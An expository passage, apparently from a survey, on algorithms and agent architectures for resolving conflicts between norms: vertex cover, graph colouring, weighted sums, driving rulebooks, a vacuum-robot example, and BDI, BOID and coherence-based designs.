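Choosing which norms to keep is the same problem as choosing which to drop. If no two kept norms conflict, every line in the graph has at least one end among the dropped norms. The kept norms are then called an independent set, and the dropped norms a vertex cover. The norms left out of the largest independent set form the smallest vertex cover.

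Both problems are NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves either one for every graph in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of norms, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Using preferred extensions doesn't avoid the difficulty, because when every attack is mutual, the largest preferred extension is a largest conflict-free set.

The problem is hard in the worst case, which many agents will never meet. If the agent has to drop only a few norms, a program can pick any remaining conflict and try both ways of resolving it, then do the same with the next conflict. Each choice at most doubles the number of possibilities, so an agent with a thousand norms that needs to drop ten of them has to explore about a thousand possibilities, which takes a computer almost no time. Real conflicts also often come in separate clusters, such as one about Friday afternoon and another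 about the travel budget, which the program can solve one at a time.

When the exact answer is out of reach, there is a simple way to drop at most twice as many norms as necessary:

1. Find two norms still on the list that conflict.
2. Drop both.
3. Repeat until no conflicts remain.

Dropping both norms in each pair the program picks removes at most twice as many norms as necessary. Any solution must drop at least one norm from each of these pairs, and no norm appears in two of them. If the program picks *m* pairs, it drops 2*m* norms, while the best solution drops at least *m*. No known fast method guarantees a fixed factor below two.

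On Alice's graph, the program might pick the theatre and the hospital, then the dinner and the paper, dropping four norms when two would have been enough. It should then restore any that fit, which improves the result. Starting with the hospital visit gives the largest set, while starting with the theatre gives a set containing the theatre and the permission.

The guarantee applies only to the number of norms dropped. Suppose an agent has a hundred norms and the best solution drops fifty. A program that drops all hundred is within a factor of two of the best, but keeps none. Theorists have proved that no fast method can guarantee keeping even one per cent of the largest possible number of norms in every graph, unless fast methods also exist for all the other problems that most theorists believe are hard.

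So the method suits an agent with few conflicts. If an agent with a hundred norms could resolve its conflicts by dropping three, the method will keep at least 94. The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of norms the agent has to give up grows.

When a conflict can involve three or more norms, the problem is called hitting set. The agent has a list of groups of norms that it cannot honour in full, and it must drop at least one norm from every group. Conflict graphs are the special case in which every group has two members, so hitting set is at least as hard as the problem for pairs. The pair method still works if the program repeatedly finds a group from which nothing has been dropped and drops all its members. When no group has more than three norms, this method drops at most three times as many norms as necessary.

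With three two-hour duties and five free hours, that means dropping all three duties when dropping one would be enough, so it is again worth restoring any that fit. For large groups, it is usually better to drop the norm that appears in the most unresolved groups, then recount and repeat. If the list begins with *m* groups, this drops at most about (ln *m* + 1) times the minimum number of norms, or roughly eight times the minimum for a thousand groups. This guarantee assumes the list of groups is already compiled, and compiling it may be the slowest part of the job.

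### Colouring the graph

Joyce's master's dissertation instead uses graph colouring, which gives each point in a graph a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The norms of each colour form a conflict-free set, so a single colouring yields several candidate sets.

The basic algorithm, *ColourResolve*, colours the graph, scores each colour, and keeps the norms with the highest-scoring colour. Finding a colouring with the fewest possible colours is also NP-hard, so Joyce uses a quick method called DSatur, which Daniel Brélaz published in 1979. At each step, DSatur colours the norm whose neighbours already have the largest number of different colours, since that norm has the fewest options left.

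The score can be the number of norms with that colour. It can also depend on rank, with the program counting how often a norm of that colour outranks a norm it conflicts with. In the tests, Joyce also subtracted the number of times such a norm is outranked.

DSatur uses two colours for Alice's graph, one for the theatre and the paper and the other for the hospital, the dinner and the permission. Scoring by number favours the second group, but scoring by rank favours the first. The theatre outranks the dinner, and the paper outranks the hospital visit and the dinner but ranks below the permission. With three wins and one loss, the first group scores 2 and the second scores −2. Under this scoring, Alice would go to the theatre and write the paper.

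No preferred extension of the pruned graph contains the paper, because the permission defeats it. In Joyce's score, the paper's two wins outweigh this defeat. An agent that understands priority strictly would consider this a mistake, since the paper does not override the permission by outranking two other norms. Conflicts with low-ranking norms also raise a norm's score, while a norm that conflicts with nothing scores zero, however important it is.

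Joyce proves that *ColourResolve* always produces an admissible set. The set is conflict-free because no line joins two norms of the same colour. Joyce treats every conflict as mutual, so each norm in the set attacks every norm that attacks it. The proof is correct, but the result is weaker than it might seem, because when all attacks are mutual, every conflict-free set is admissible, even one containing a single trivial norm. Rank affects only the score, so an admissible set may not respect rank.

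*ColourResolve* can also drop norms needlessly. A norm without any conflicts can have any colour, so the agent loses it if the program chooses a different colour. A second version, *ColourResolveComplete*, chooses a colour and then goes through the other norms, adding each one that conflicts with nothing in the set. Joyce proves that the result is a *complete extension*, an admissible set that contains every norm it defends. If the set defends a norm, it attacks all that norm's rivals. None of the rivals can then be in the set, so the program would have added the norm.

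Joyce leaves producing a preferred extension, or a *stable* one (a conflict-free set that attacks every norm outside it), to future work. But *ColourResolveComplete* already produces both under Dung's definition of a preferred extension, instead of Joyce's definition by size. The program leaves out a norm only if it conflicts with a norm in the set. Since all conflicts are mutual, the set attacks every norm outside it, and no norm could be added without a conflict.

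The colouring does not always produce a *largest* set, as Joyce shows with a graph of six norms. One such graph has three norms, *x*, *y* and *z*, that all conflict with one another, and three more that are compatible with one another but each conflict with a different two of *x*, *y* and *z*. The colouring needs three colours for *x*, *y* and *z*, and each of the other norms has to share a colour with whichever of those three it does not conflict with. Each colour therefore has two norms, and no third norm is compatible with both. Yet the agent could have kept the three norms that are compatible with one another.

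### How well colouring performs

Joyce repeated the experiment with sixteen norms and overlaid a scaled image of the results on the original chart. Both versions of the algorithm kept more norms than random drop, and scoring by number kept slightly more than scoring by rank. Adding the norms that fit helped most when the program scored by rank and there were few conflicts, which is when a colour chosen for its victories is most likely to leave out harmless norms.

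One of Joyce's comparisons cannot be right. The dissertation reports that colouring by number did about as well as the largest conflict-free set, and that preferred extensions did better than colouring. But every preferred extension is conflict-free, so it can't contain more norms than the largest conflict-free set. The slides by Oren and colleagues put these two in the right order. Most likely, the labels of two curves were swapped, either in the caption of the original chart or in Joyce's reading of it. If so, colouring did about as well as preferred extensions and worse than the largest set, which would be a good result for a quick method.

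Joyce also infers that the colour with the most norms is often a largest conflict-free set, because the program could seldom add anything to it. This doesn't follow, because a set that can't be added to is maximal but may still be smaller than another conflict-free set. In the six-norm graph, each colour is maximal with two norms, but the largest conflict-free set has three.

Another apparent error is in the formula for the recency score. Joyce says correctly that the more recent norm prevails under *lex posterior*, but the formula counts a win for a norm when its date is *earlier* than its rival's. The same mistake appears in the sentence that explains the formula. Reversing the inequality would correct the formula. The code in the appendix seems to let the later norm win. Either way, the direction makes no difference to the results on average, because Joyce ranked the sixteen norms arbitrarily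 and placed the conflicts at random.

A further test measured rank instead of number, with 250 random graphs for each number of conflicts. When all 120 pairs conflicted, the program kept only the highest-ranked norm, which scores 15 because it outranks the other fifteen. Joyce was surprised that adding the norms that fit changed neither the total score nor the average score per norm. Both can hardly be exactly true where the program adds norms, because dividing an unchanged total above zero by more norms must lower the average. The changes may have been too small to see on the chart.

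Joyce's last two algorithms curtail norms instead of dropping them. *ColourCurtail* keeps the best colour in full. It then accepts the remaining colours one at a time, narrowing their norms wherever they conflict with those already accepted. *ColourCurtailComplete* adds any other norms that fit to each colour before moving on, so it narrows some norms less. Joyce estimates that its running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of norms.

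These two algorithms keep every norm on the list, though sometimes in a form that no longer requires anything, so Joyce did not test them by counting norms. Comparing them with the others would require measuring how much of each norm survives and how much the lost part mattered.

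## Weighing norms instead of counting them

By counting norms, the nurse would return nine library books and lose her licence. She can avoid this if she gives each norm a weight, which is a number for the cost of failing to honour it, and drops the norms with the lowest total weight. Write *D* for the set of norms she drops and *w*(*n*) for the weight of norm *n*. She looks for the *D* that minimises

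W(*D*) = Σ *w*(*n*), summed over every norm *n* in *D*,

among all the sets whose removal leaves no conflict. Counting is the special case in which every norm has weight 1.

Suppose that a norm of weight 7 conflicts with two norms of weight 3 each, which are compatible with each other. Counting would drop the single norm, but weighing would drop the other two because their combined weight is 6, which is less than 7. If the single norm had weight 5, both methods would drop it. If it had weight 6, the two options would tie by weight.

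Weights also remove some of the odd results of counting. A permission can have weight zero, once the agent has worked out which obligations it cancels. If Bob splits Alice's promise about the theatre into three, the parts can share the original weight, so the split doesn't change the result. But someone has to divide the weight, because a program that gave every new norm the same standard weight would in effect be counting norms.

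The weighted problem is at least as hard to solve as the unweighted one. The quick method of dropping both norms in each conflicting pair works badly here, since it could drop a norm of weight 100 because it conflicts with a norm of weight 1. A better method is to take each conflicting pair in turn, subtract the smaller remaining weight from both norms, and drop any norm that reaches zero, skipping pairs that have already lost a norm. If a norm of weight 7 conflicts with two norms of weight 3, its weight falls to 4 and then to 1, and only the two lighter norms are dropped. The total weight dropped is at most twice the minimum. Any solution must drop at least one norm from each conflicting pair, so it drops at least the sum of the amounts subtracted, and this method drops at most twice that sum because it subtracts each amount from two norms.

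### When a sum reproduces a strict ranking

Under a strict ranking, no number of lesser norms outweighs a greater one. The agent compares two options by the highest-ranked norm on which they differ and ignores everything below it. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by the first letter on which they differ. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car behind a broken-down vehicle. A path that ends in a collision ranks last, whatever else it achieves. The path that makes the most progress never returns to the car's lane, so it ranks below one that makes slightly less progress but does return.

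A sum gives the same results as a strict ranking if each weight exceeds the total of all the lower ones. The weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have this property, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, list the eight possible outcomes for three ranked rules. Giving the rules A, B and C the weights 4, 2 and 1 puts the outcomes in the same order:

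| Rank of the outcome | Rules the car satisfies | Weight of the rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 |
| 3 | A, C | 2 |
| 4 | A | 3 |
| 5 | B, C | 4 |
| 6 | B | 5 |
| 7 | C | 6 |
| 8 | none | 7 |

Veer and colleagues wanted a sum because standard optimisation software can handle it. A planner that works through a ranking of *N* rules may have to solve 2^*N* problems in the worst case, while their planner solves two. Each weight is slightly more than double the one below it (2.01 times in the simulations), which leaves room for a tie-breaker based on how wide a margin the car satisfies the rules by. In simulated traffic, the planner produced a new plan seven to ten times a second.

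When weights imitate a ranking, the weight a norm needs depends on how many lower-ranked norms it must outweigh. If the nurse's nine favours have weight 1 each, the course needs a weight above 9 to outweigh them all. If she promises a tenth favour, a weight of 10 is no longer enough. Adding a norm may therefore require new weights even though the existing ranking still holds.

The trick also depends on treating each norm as either kept or broken. If breaches come in degrees, a small enough breach of the top rule will always carry a smaller penalty than a serious breach of a lower one, however large the top weight is. Halder and colleagues note that in general no single score then reproduces the ranking. They instead round each degree of violation to one of a limited number of steps and write the results side by side as the digits of one number, with the top rule first. The program uses binary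 digits, but in decimal, violations of 2, 0 and 9 would become 209, which counts as less serious than 210. The drawback is that two plans count as equal on a rule if they differ by less than one step.

### Two promises to friends and one to the boss

Oren and colleagues left open whether two promises to friends outweigh one to the boss. The answer seems to depend on why the boss ranks higher. If the boss has authority over Alice's evening, the number of friends is irrelevant, because no number of them can release Alice from her work. But perhaps Alice ranks her boss first only because work usually matters more than a dinner. Then the ranking is a rough estimate of what is at stake, and two dinners may well matter more than one memo.

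An agent that adds up the weights of the norms it breaks assumes that the losses are separate. Suppose Alice has promised to water a neighbour's plants on Saturday and again on Sunday. Missing one day does no harm, but missing both kills the plants. No pair of weights can represent this, since each weight would have to be zero while their sum was large. The agent would need an extra penalty for breaking both promises.

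Adding up weights also allows many minor obligations to outweigh a serious one. If keeping the nurse's licence has weight 100 and returning a library book has weight 1, then 101 books outweigh the licence. Raising the licence's weight to 1,000 only raises the number of books needed to 1,001. Anyone who thinks that no number of library books could justify losing the licence has to rank the licence strictly above the books, but can still add up weights when comparing one set of books with another.

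### A robot that pays for every suspension

So far the agent has known what would happen if it dropped a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use weights where the results of an action are uncertain. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wanders between them and makes messes. The robot has up to four norms:

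| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The method has five steps.

1. **Write each norm as a weight and a formula.** The formulas are in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The first norm becomes "always, the rooms are clean".
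2. **Turn each formula into an automaton.** This is a simple machine with a finite number of states, which moves from one state to another according to what is true at each moment. The states it visits forever, and those it eventually leaves for good, determine whether the robot's history satisfies the formula.
3. **Keep or suspend.** At each moment the robot chooses an ordinary action, and also whether to keep or suspend each norm. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays where it is, as if that moment had not happened.
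4. **Charge for the suspension.** Each suspended moment costs the norm's weight, multiplied by 0.99 for every moment that has already passed. Later suspensions are therefore slightly cheaper, and suspending a norm forever costs 100 times its weight instead of an infinite amount.
5. **Solve one combined problem.** The program joins all the automata to a model of the rooms that gives the probability of each result of each action. It then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost, among those that let every automaton go on accepting the robot's history indefinitely.

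*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines the cost more simply. Each norm has a smallest set of moments that one would have to delete from the robot's history so that the rest satisfies the norm. The cost is the sum, over all norms, of that set's discounted size times the norm's weight.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the program in four scenarios. In the first, the robot has only the norm about cleaning. It can't obey this norm perfectly, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as possible and then recharges, briefly suspending the norm so that it doesn't have to suspend it forever.

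In the second scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200. The robot therefore waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if it needs cleaning.

Broken glass in the third scenario can damage the robot and injure the person. The person has a one in eight chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot instead vacuums up the glass, which carries a penalty of 200.

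In the fourth scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Reaching the person takes one step, and the probability that the call is still going on is 0.8. Interrupting has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever adds another 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass on the floor.

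These are sensible choices, and Kasenberg reports that the results matched the researchers' intuitions. But the researchers also chose the weights, so the scenarios test whether the program finds the behaviour with the lowest total weight of violations, not whether the weights are right.

The third scenario suggests a good reason to prefer weighted sums to a strict ranking when outcomes are uncertain. With these weights, the robot should accept damage with a weight of 200 to prevent an immediate injury with a weight of 40,000 only if the probability of the injury is above 0.5%, since 0.005 × 40,000 = 200. Under a strict ranking, it would have to damage itself to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. Almost every action slightly changes the probability of something terrible, so the lower norms would hardly ever affect what the robot did.

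The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give sixteen combinations of keeping and suspending for every ordinary action, and twenty norms give over a million. The program also has to know all the probabilities in advance. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less than present ones. They consider using the average penalty per step instead, but then a temporary violation wouldn't count at all.

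### Combining levels with weights

An agent can combine sums and strict rankings when weighing its norms. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) does this using answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and a solver finds consistent sets of statements that satisfy them. A weak constraint is a rule that the solver may break for a penalty, and it has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level, and so on.

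For example, a parent has arranged dinner with a friend, but her child needs to go to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues put helping the child on a higher level than the dinner, so no number of dinners could outweigh it. Where lesser obligations should be able to add up, they put all the obligations on one level. Three obligations might each have weight *k*, and a fourth that conflicts with all of them might have weight 3*k*. The three together then tie with the fourth, but any two of them are outweighed by it. Alice could answer the question about her boss this way, by giving each promise to a friend weight 3 and the promise to her boss weight 5. The promise to her boss would then outweigh a promise to one friend, but not promises to two.

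Hatschka and colleagues tested their encoding on the video game Pac-man, with added norms against eating ghosts. Their program filtered the moves of a trained player, as did an earlier program by Neufeld and colleagues, which they used for comparison. When the norms protected both ghosts, the player ate about 31 ghosts per thousand games with the new program and 43 with the earlier one. When only the blue ghost was protected, the player ate it about once per thousand games with the new program and ten times with the earlier one, but won 90.6% of games with the new program and 94.0% with the earlier one. Hatschka and colleagues think the win rate was lower probably because their program treats eating the ghost as worse than losing a game.

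A third version of the game had norms that could conflict, including a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost. All the obligations in the published encoding of this version have weight 1, and only their levels differ. The experiment therefore tested how norms are ranked more than how lesser norms add up.

Hatschka and colleagues contrast their method with that of Robert Kowalski and Ken Satoh, who treat obligation as optimal goal satisfaction. Kowalski and Satoh turn an obligation that the agent can break into an either-or goal, which is met if the agent either does what the norm requires or incurs some bad consequence. Every such goal must be met. The program finds ways to do this, and a separate preference determines which is best.

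Sartre's student either joins the fight or incurs one bad consequence, and either stays with his mother or incurs another. He can't both join and stay, so every outcome includes at least one of the consequences. If he prefers to incur as few as possible, joining and staying are equally good, and both are better than doing neither. Weighting the consequences could break the tie without changing the goals. Keeping the preference separate from the goals also helps when time is short, because the program can stop early and use the best solution it has found. Hatschka and colleagues object that the approach lacks a systematic way to define the preference.

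### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

Much of the recent work on weighing norms concerns self-driving cars. A car sometimes can't follow all its rules at once, for instance when it can avoid a collision only by driving onto the hard shoulder. Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least, given their priorities.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines each rule as a function that scores how badly any possible course of events violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unordered. In a simple example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays at most one metre into the next lane can get a score of 1 for breaking the lane-keeping rule.

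These scores solve a problem with norms that an agent must either keep or drop. A driver who goes 2 km/h over a 45 km/h limit has broken it, but that is no reason to ignore the limit from then on.

Halder and colleagues report that weighted sums are the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, but they list several difficulties. The right weights vary greatly with the situation, people easily misinterpret them, and the scores often need converting to a common scale first. A weighted sum also can't select certain compromises. Suppose you can be on time for one friend and ten minutes late for another, or six minutes late for both. If the penalty is proportional to the delay, no pair of weights gives the compromise the lowest total. With equal weights, the compromise scores 12 and being late for only one friend scores 10. With unequal weights, it is even better to be late only for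 the friend with the lower weight. You could make the compromise win by having the penalty grow faster than the delay. With equal weights, squaring the minutes gives 72 for the compromise and 100 for either alternative.

Recent projects also let priorities depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, arranges rules in groups whose order can change. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above the rules of the road, so it may drive against traffic for a while. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys another approach, which writes exceptions into the rules. For example, a car must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. The rule then justifies crossing to pass, and no weighing is needed. But Halder and colleagues point out that listing every combination of conflicting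 rules in advance is often infeasible, so cars usually have to resolve some conflicts on the road.

### Where the weights come from

Someone has to specify the weights before Kasenberg and Scheutz's program starts. The issuer of a norm could do this, for example by setting the fine for breaking it. This works if a single authority sets all the fines. If every issuer can set its own, Alice's boss has a reason to inflate the weight of the paper.

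Another option is to calculate the numbers from information the agent already has. Joyce's score for a norm, for instance, depends on how many conflicting norms it outranks. These scores are easy to obtain, but they don't measure what anyone would lose if the agent broke the norm.

Kasenberg describes a way to learn weights by watching people. Given a list of norms and a record of behaviour, a program searches for the weights with which the robot's method would choose behaviour closest to the record. This could work well where people make many difficult choices between the same norms. But a single choice reveals little, since somebody who keeps a norm of weight 7 and breaks two of weight 3 would do the same if the first had weight 70. The program would also learn people's faults. If people in the record often interrupt phone calls out of rudeness, it will give a low weight to the norm against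 interrupting.

The threshold at which a rule counts as broken can matter as much as the rule's weight. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, each with a priority level and a threshold. The car must stay at least 50 centimetres from pedestrians and cyclists, and a general strictness factor of 1.25 raises this to 62.5 centimetres. Whether passing someone at 60 centimetres breaks this high-priority rule therefore depends on a factor the designers chose. Two of the 25 rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive and are not legal or safety requirements.

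### When the weights are slightly wrong

In the first example, the agent drops two norms of weight 3 to save one of weight 7. This choice is certain to be right only if each true weight is known to differ from its estimate by less than 1/13, or about 7.7%. In general, this limit is the difference between the total weights dropped under the two options, divided by their sum, counting only norms that one option drops and the other keeps. Here that is (7 − 6)/(7 + 6).

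However, small errors in the weights can change the choice only when the options have nearly equal total weight, so the resulting mistake is not very serious. If every true weight is within 10% of its estimate, the true total weight of the norms the agent drops is at most 1.1/0.9 times the lowest possible, or about 22% more. This bound doesn't hold if the agent has overlooked a norm or given it a tenth of its proper weight.

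Weights that imitate a strict ranking are more sensitive to error. With ten ranks and weights that double each time, the top norm has weight 512 and the other nine total 511, so errors of 0.1% in the weights can make the nine outweigh the top norm. If the weights instead grow tenfold at each rank, the top norm outweighs all the others together even if every weight is wrong by 75%.

The robot would still choose to warn the person on the phone even if the weights were fairly inaccurate. The warning carries a penalty of 103.96 and vacuuming carries one of 200, so all the weights could be wrong by 30% without changing which penalty is lower. The choice is more sensitive to the discount for later breaches. If each step multiplied the penalty by 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever would be 200 instead of 100. The total penalty for the warning would then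 be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. A designer who can check only one of these numbers should probably check the discount.

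## When a norm has become the agent's own intention

Weights measure how much a norm matters, but not how much the agent has already done to fulfil it. Suppose Alice is on the bus to the theatre when her mother rings and asks her to make the visit she promised. All the methods described so far would treat the promise to Bob as if Alice were still at home, because the conflicts and the weights are the same. Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens when an agent adopts somebody else's norm as its own intention.

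### From a rule to a plan

Many software agents that reason about norms use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes how such an agent usually works. Its beliefs are its model of the world, its desires are objectives it might pursue, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. In each cycle, the agent observes its surroundings, updates its beliefs, works out which desires it could now satisfy, selects some of them and commits to plans for achieving them.

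A norm starts outside this cycle, because somebody else issued it. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, bring it in step by step:

1. **Recognition.** The agent learns of the norm, either because somebody states it or by watching what others do and what they get punished for.
2. **Activation.** When the norm's conditions hold, the agent creates an *instance* of it, which is an unconditional obligation, prohibition or permission for the present case.
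3. **Compliance.** The agent decides which of the active instances to follow.
4. **Adoption.** It turns those instances into desires of its own.
5. **Planning.** It weighs these desires with its others and chooses a plan, which it then intends to carry out.

An agent can stop after any of these steps. Alice may know that she promised to visit her mother and that visiting hours are tonight, without having decided to go. An earlier framework called EMIL leaves out the compliance decision, so its agents obey every norm they recognise.

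In this design, conflicting norms can both survive as desires, because an agent can desire something and also desire to avoid it, provided the two strengths add up to no more than 1. Alice could want to be at the theatre with strength 0.6 because of Bob, and want not to be there with strength 0.4 because of her mother. But she can only be in one place at eight o'clock, so she must settle the conflict by the time she plans her evening.

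Some conflicts only concern how to carry out a plan. In an example from Meneguzzi and colleagues, heavy rain threatens a high-risk area, and the emergency services plan to evacuate everybody to another area. A norm forbids evacuating people to unsafe areas. Their design rules out only the unsafe destinations, whereas some earlier designs would have discarded the whole plan. The agent considers breaking norms, selectively and a few at a time, when it cannot otherwise achieve its goal.

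### Intentions have to fit together

The BDI model draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are not just a combination of beliefs and desires. He thought of them as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. Alice can intend to go to the theatre before she has decided how to get there. On Bratman's account, intentions have three features that desires lack:

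- They must be jointly achievable. Given what Alice believes, it must be possible for her to carry out all her intentions together.
- They shape further planning. Once Alice intends to go to the theatre, she needs to find a way of getting there, and she can ignore invitations to be somewhere else.
- They resist reconsideration. Alice doesn't reopen the question of how to spend the evening at every bus stop.

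These features suit an agent with limited time to think. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for such an agent, in which a major role of its plans is to limit how much more it has to reason.

Norms don't need to be jointly achievable. Alice can accept that she owes Bob an evening at the theatre and her mother a visit, and know that she can't do both, without making a mistake in her reasoning. But intending to do both would be a mistake, because she would then be looking up buses to two places for the same hour, and at least one of the plans would have to fail.

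She therefore has to drop at least one norm from her intentions, but she need not deny that it binds her. This clarifies the conflict-free sets of the earlier sections. The set Alice chooses has to be free of conflict because she will intend every norm in it, although the full list of norms that bind her can contain any number of conflicts.

An agent can also pursue two incompatible things for a while without intending both. Bratman imagined an ambidextrous person playing two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but aiming at both gives the player a better chance of hitting one. It seems reasonable to try for each target, though it would be unreasonable to plan on hitting both. In the same way, Alice can keep her theatre ticket in the afternoon while she asks the hospital about late visiting hours, but only until she has to get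 on a bus.

### When an agent may give up an intention

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to state exactly how stable an intention should be. They treat an intention as a goal that the agent has chosen and will keep until certain conditions hold. Rao and Georgeff (1991) summarise these conditions in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. A *fanatically* committed agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. An agent with a *relativised* commitment may also give up the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds, for example that the reason for the goal has gone.

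A norm conflict does not by itself meet either of the fanatic's conditions. At five o'clock Alice has kept neither promise and could still keep either one, but not both. If she is fanatically committed to the theatre, she must turn her mother down, however ill her mother is, because she can still get to the play. If she adopted both promises without noticing the clash, she will keep whichever one she happens to set out for first and drop the other once it is too late to keep it. By then she has a good reason to drop it, but she has chosen between the two by accident.

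With a relativised commitment, the result depends on the condition attached:

| Alice's intention | What releases her |
|---|---|
| go to the theatre, as long as Bob holds her to her promise | Bob lets her off |
| write the paper tonight, as long as it is due tonight | somebody with the authority to do so extends the deadline |
| go to the theatre, unless a more important norm conflicts with it | she finds such a norm |

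Her mother's call leaves the first two intentions in place, since Bob still expects her and the deadline has not moved. It releases her from the third if the visit is more important than the play. To judge that, she needs the priorities or weights from the earlier sections. Cohen and Levesque's conditions therefore help determine when Alice may reconsider her decision, but not which promise she should keep.

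If every intention carried the third condition, Alice would have to compare each new norm with everything she intends, and she would lose much of the benefit of having made up her mind.

### Putting attitudes in order

The BOID architecture, which Broersen, Dastani and others presented in 2001, takes its name from beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. When these conflict, the agent uses a fixed order to decide which prevails. Beliefs normally come first, to prevent wishful thinking. The order of the others determines the agent's character, so a selfish agent puts its desires above its obligations and a social agent does the opposite.

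What Alice does on the bus depends on the relative order of intentions and obligations. If intentions come first, she goes on to the theatre. If obligations come first, her obligation to get off and visit her mother doesn't automatically take priority, because she promised Bob too, so the theatre is an obligation as well as an intention. The order of the four attitudes can't resolve a conflict between two obligations, so it has to be supplemented with a ranking of the obligations themselves. Putting intentions first avoids this problem only by favouring the promise she happens to have adopted already.

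Criado, Argente and colleagues object that the only norms BOID handles are obligations, and that a programmer has to build these in beforehand. A BOID agent can't learn a new norm while it is running.

In *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, Gaertner and Toni (2008) have the agent rank individual norms, beliefs, desires and intentions instead of the four categories. They represent a norm as a rule that leads from some of the agent's attitudes to another, such as "if you believe you are thirsty, intend to go to the bar".

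Their main example is a male dancer in a traditional ballroom who finds a male friend attractive. Three of his rules matter here:

- If he believes somebody is attractive, he should desire to dance with them.
- If he desires to do something, he should intend to do it.
- If he believes somebody is of his own sex, he should not intend to dance with them.

Together, these rules make him both intend and not intend to dance with his friend. Gaertner and Toni do not allow this, so they make the two rules about intentions depend on assumptions, which lets either rule block the other. If neither rule is preferred, a credulous dancer may accept either conclusion and a sceptical one accepts neither. If one is preferred, the lower-ranked rule applies only if the higher-ranked one does not.

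Suppose the dancer ranks the norm about attractive people highest, the norm about his own sex next, and the rule that turns desires into intentions last. He then doesn't intend to dance with his friend, even though his desire to do so came from his most important norm. This is because Gaertner and Toni compare only the last rule used to reach each conclusion, which is known as the last-link principle. The principle makes the comparison simple, but it can oddly leave out the importance of a norm the agent has adopted. Once a promise has become a desire, for example, the last rule used is a general one about acting on desires.

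The preferences can also depend on circumstances. A thirsty dancer keeps dancing if he considers himself a gentleman, but leaves his partner for the bar if he is selfish. A few trips to the bar can change whether he considers himself a gentleman.

However, intending to dance and intending to go to the bar don't contradict each other the way intending and not intending to dance do. They conflict because nobody can carry out both at once. Gaertner and Toni were still considering how to handle such cases. Alice's conflicts are all of this type, so her programmer would need to add a rule that somebody who intends to be at the theatre does not intend to be at the hospital.

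### Keeping the norms that fit best

Criado and colleagues, whose program assigns a university's websites to a slow or fast server, object to fixed orders of this kind because circumstances change. They instead draw on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, which involves finding the set of elements that fit together best.

The program draws a graph of the active norm instances, the norms they come from, and the relevant beliefs and desires. A positive link joins two elements that support each other, and a negative link joins two that conflict. The program then accepts some elements and rejects the others. A positive link is *satisfied* if the agent accepts both of its ends or rejects both. A negative link is satisfied if the agent accepts exactly one end. Writing *A* for the accepted set and ζ(*v*, *w*) for the weight of the link between *v* and *w*,

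coherence(*A*) = Σ |ζ(*v*, *w*)|, summed over every satisfied link.

The agent chooses the set with the highest total. It can reject only norm instances, because the aim is to decide which norms to follow, not to revise its beliefs or desires.

The weights come from numbers between 0 and 1. Let *s* be the importance of a norm, *e* the ease of complying with an instance of it, and *d* the strength of a desire.

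| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| a norm and its instance | max(0, *s* + *e* − 1), divided by 3, or by 2 if the norm has no activation condition |
| two instances that support each other | max(0, *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1) |
| two instances that conflict | −min(*e*₁, *e*₂) |
| a desire and an obligation that serves it | max(0, *e* + *d* − 1) |
| a desire and a prohibition that frustrates it | −min(*e*, *d*) |

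In the website example, an obligation (importance 1) and a permission (0.3) favour the fast server, while a general ban (0.6) and a security ban (0.8) oppose using it. Every instance is as easy as possible to comply with, so *e* is always 1. The two best sets are these:

| | Obligation and permission | Two bans |
|---|---|---|
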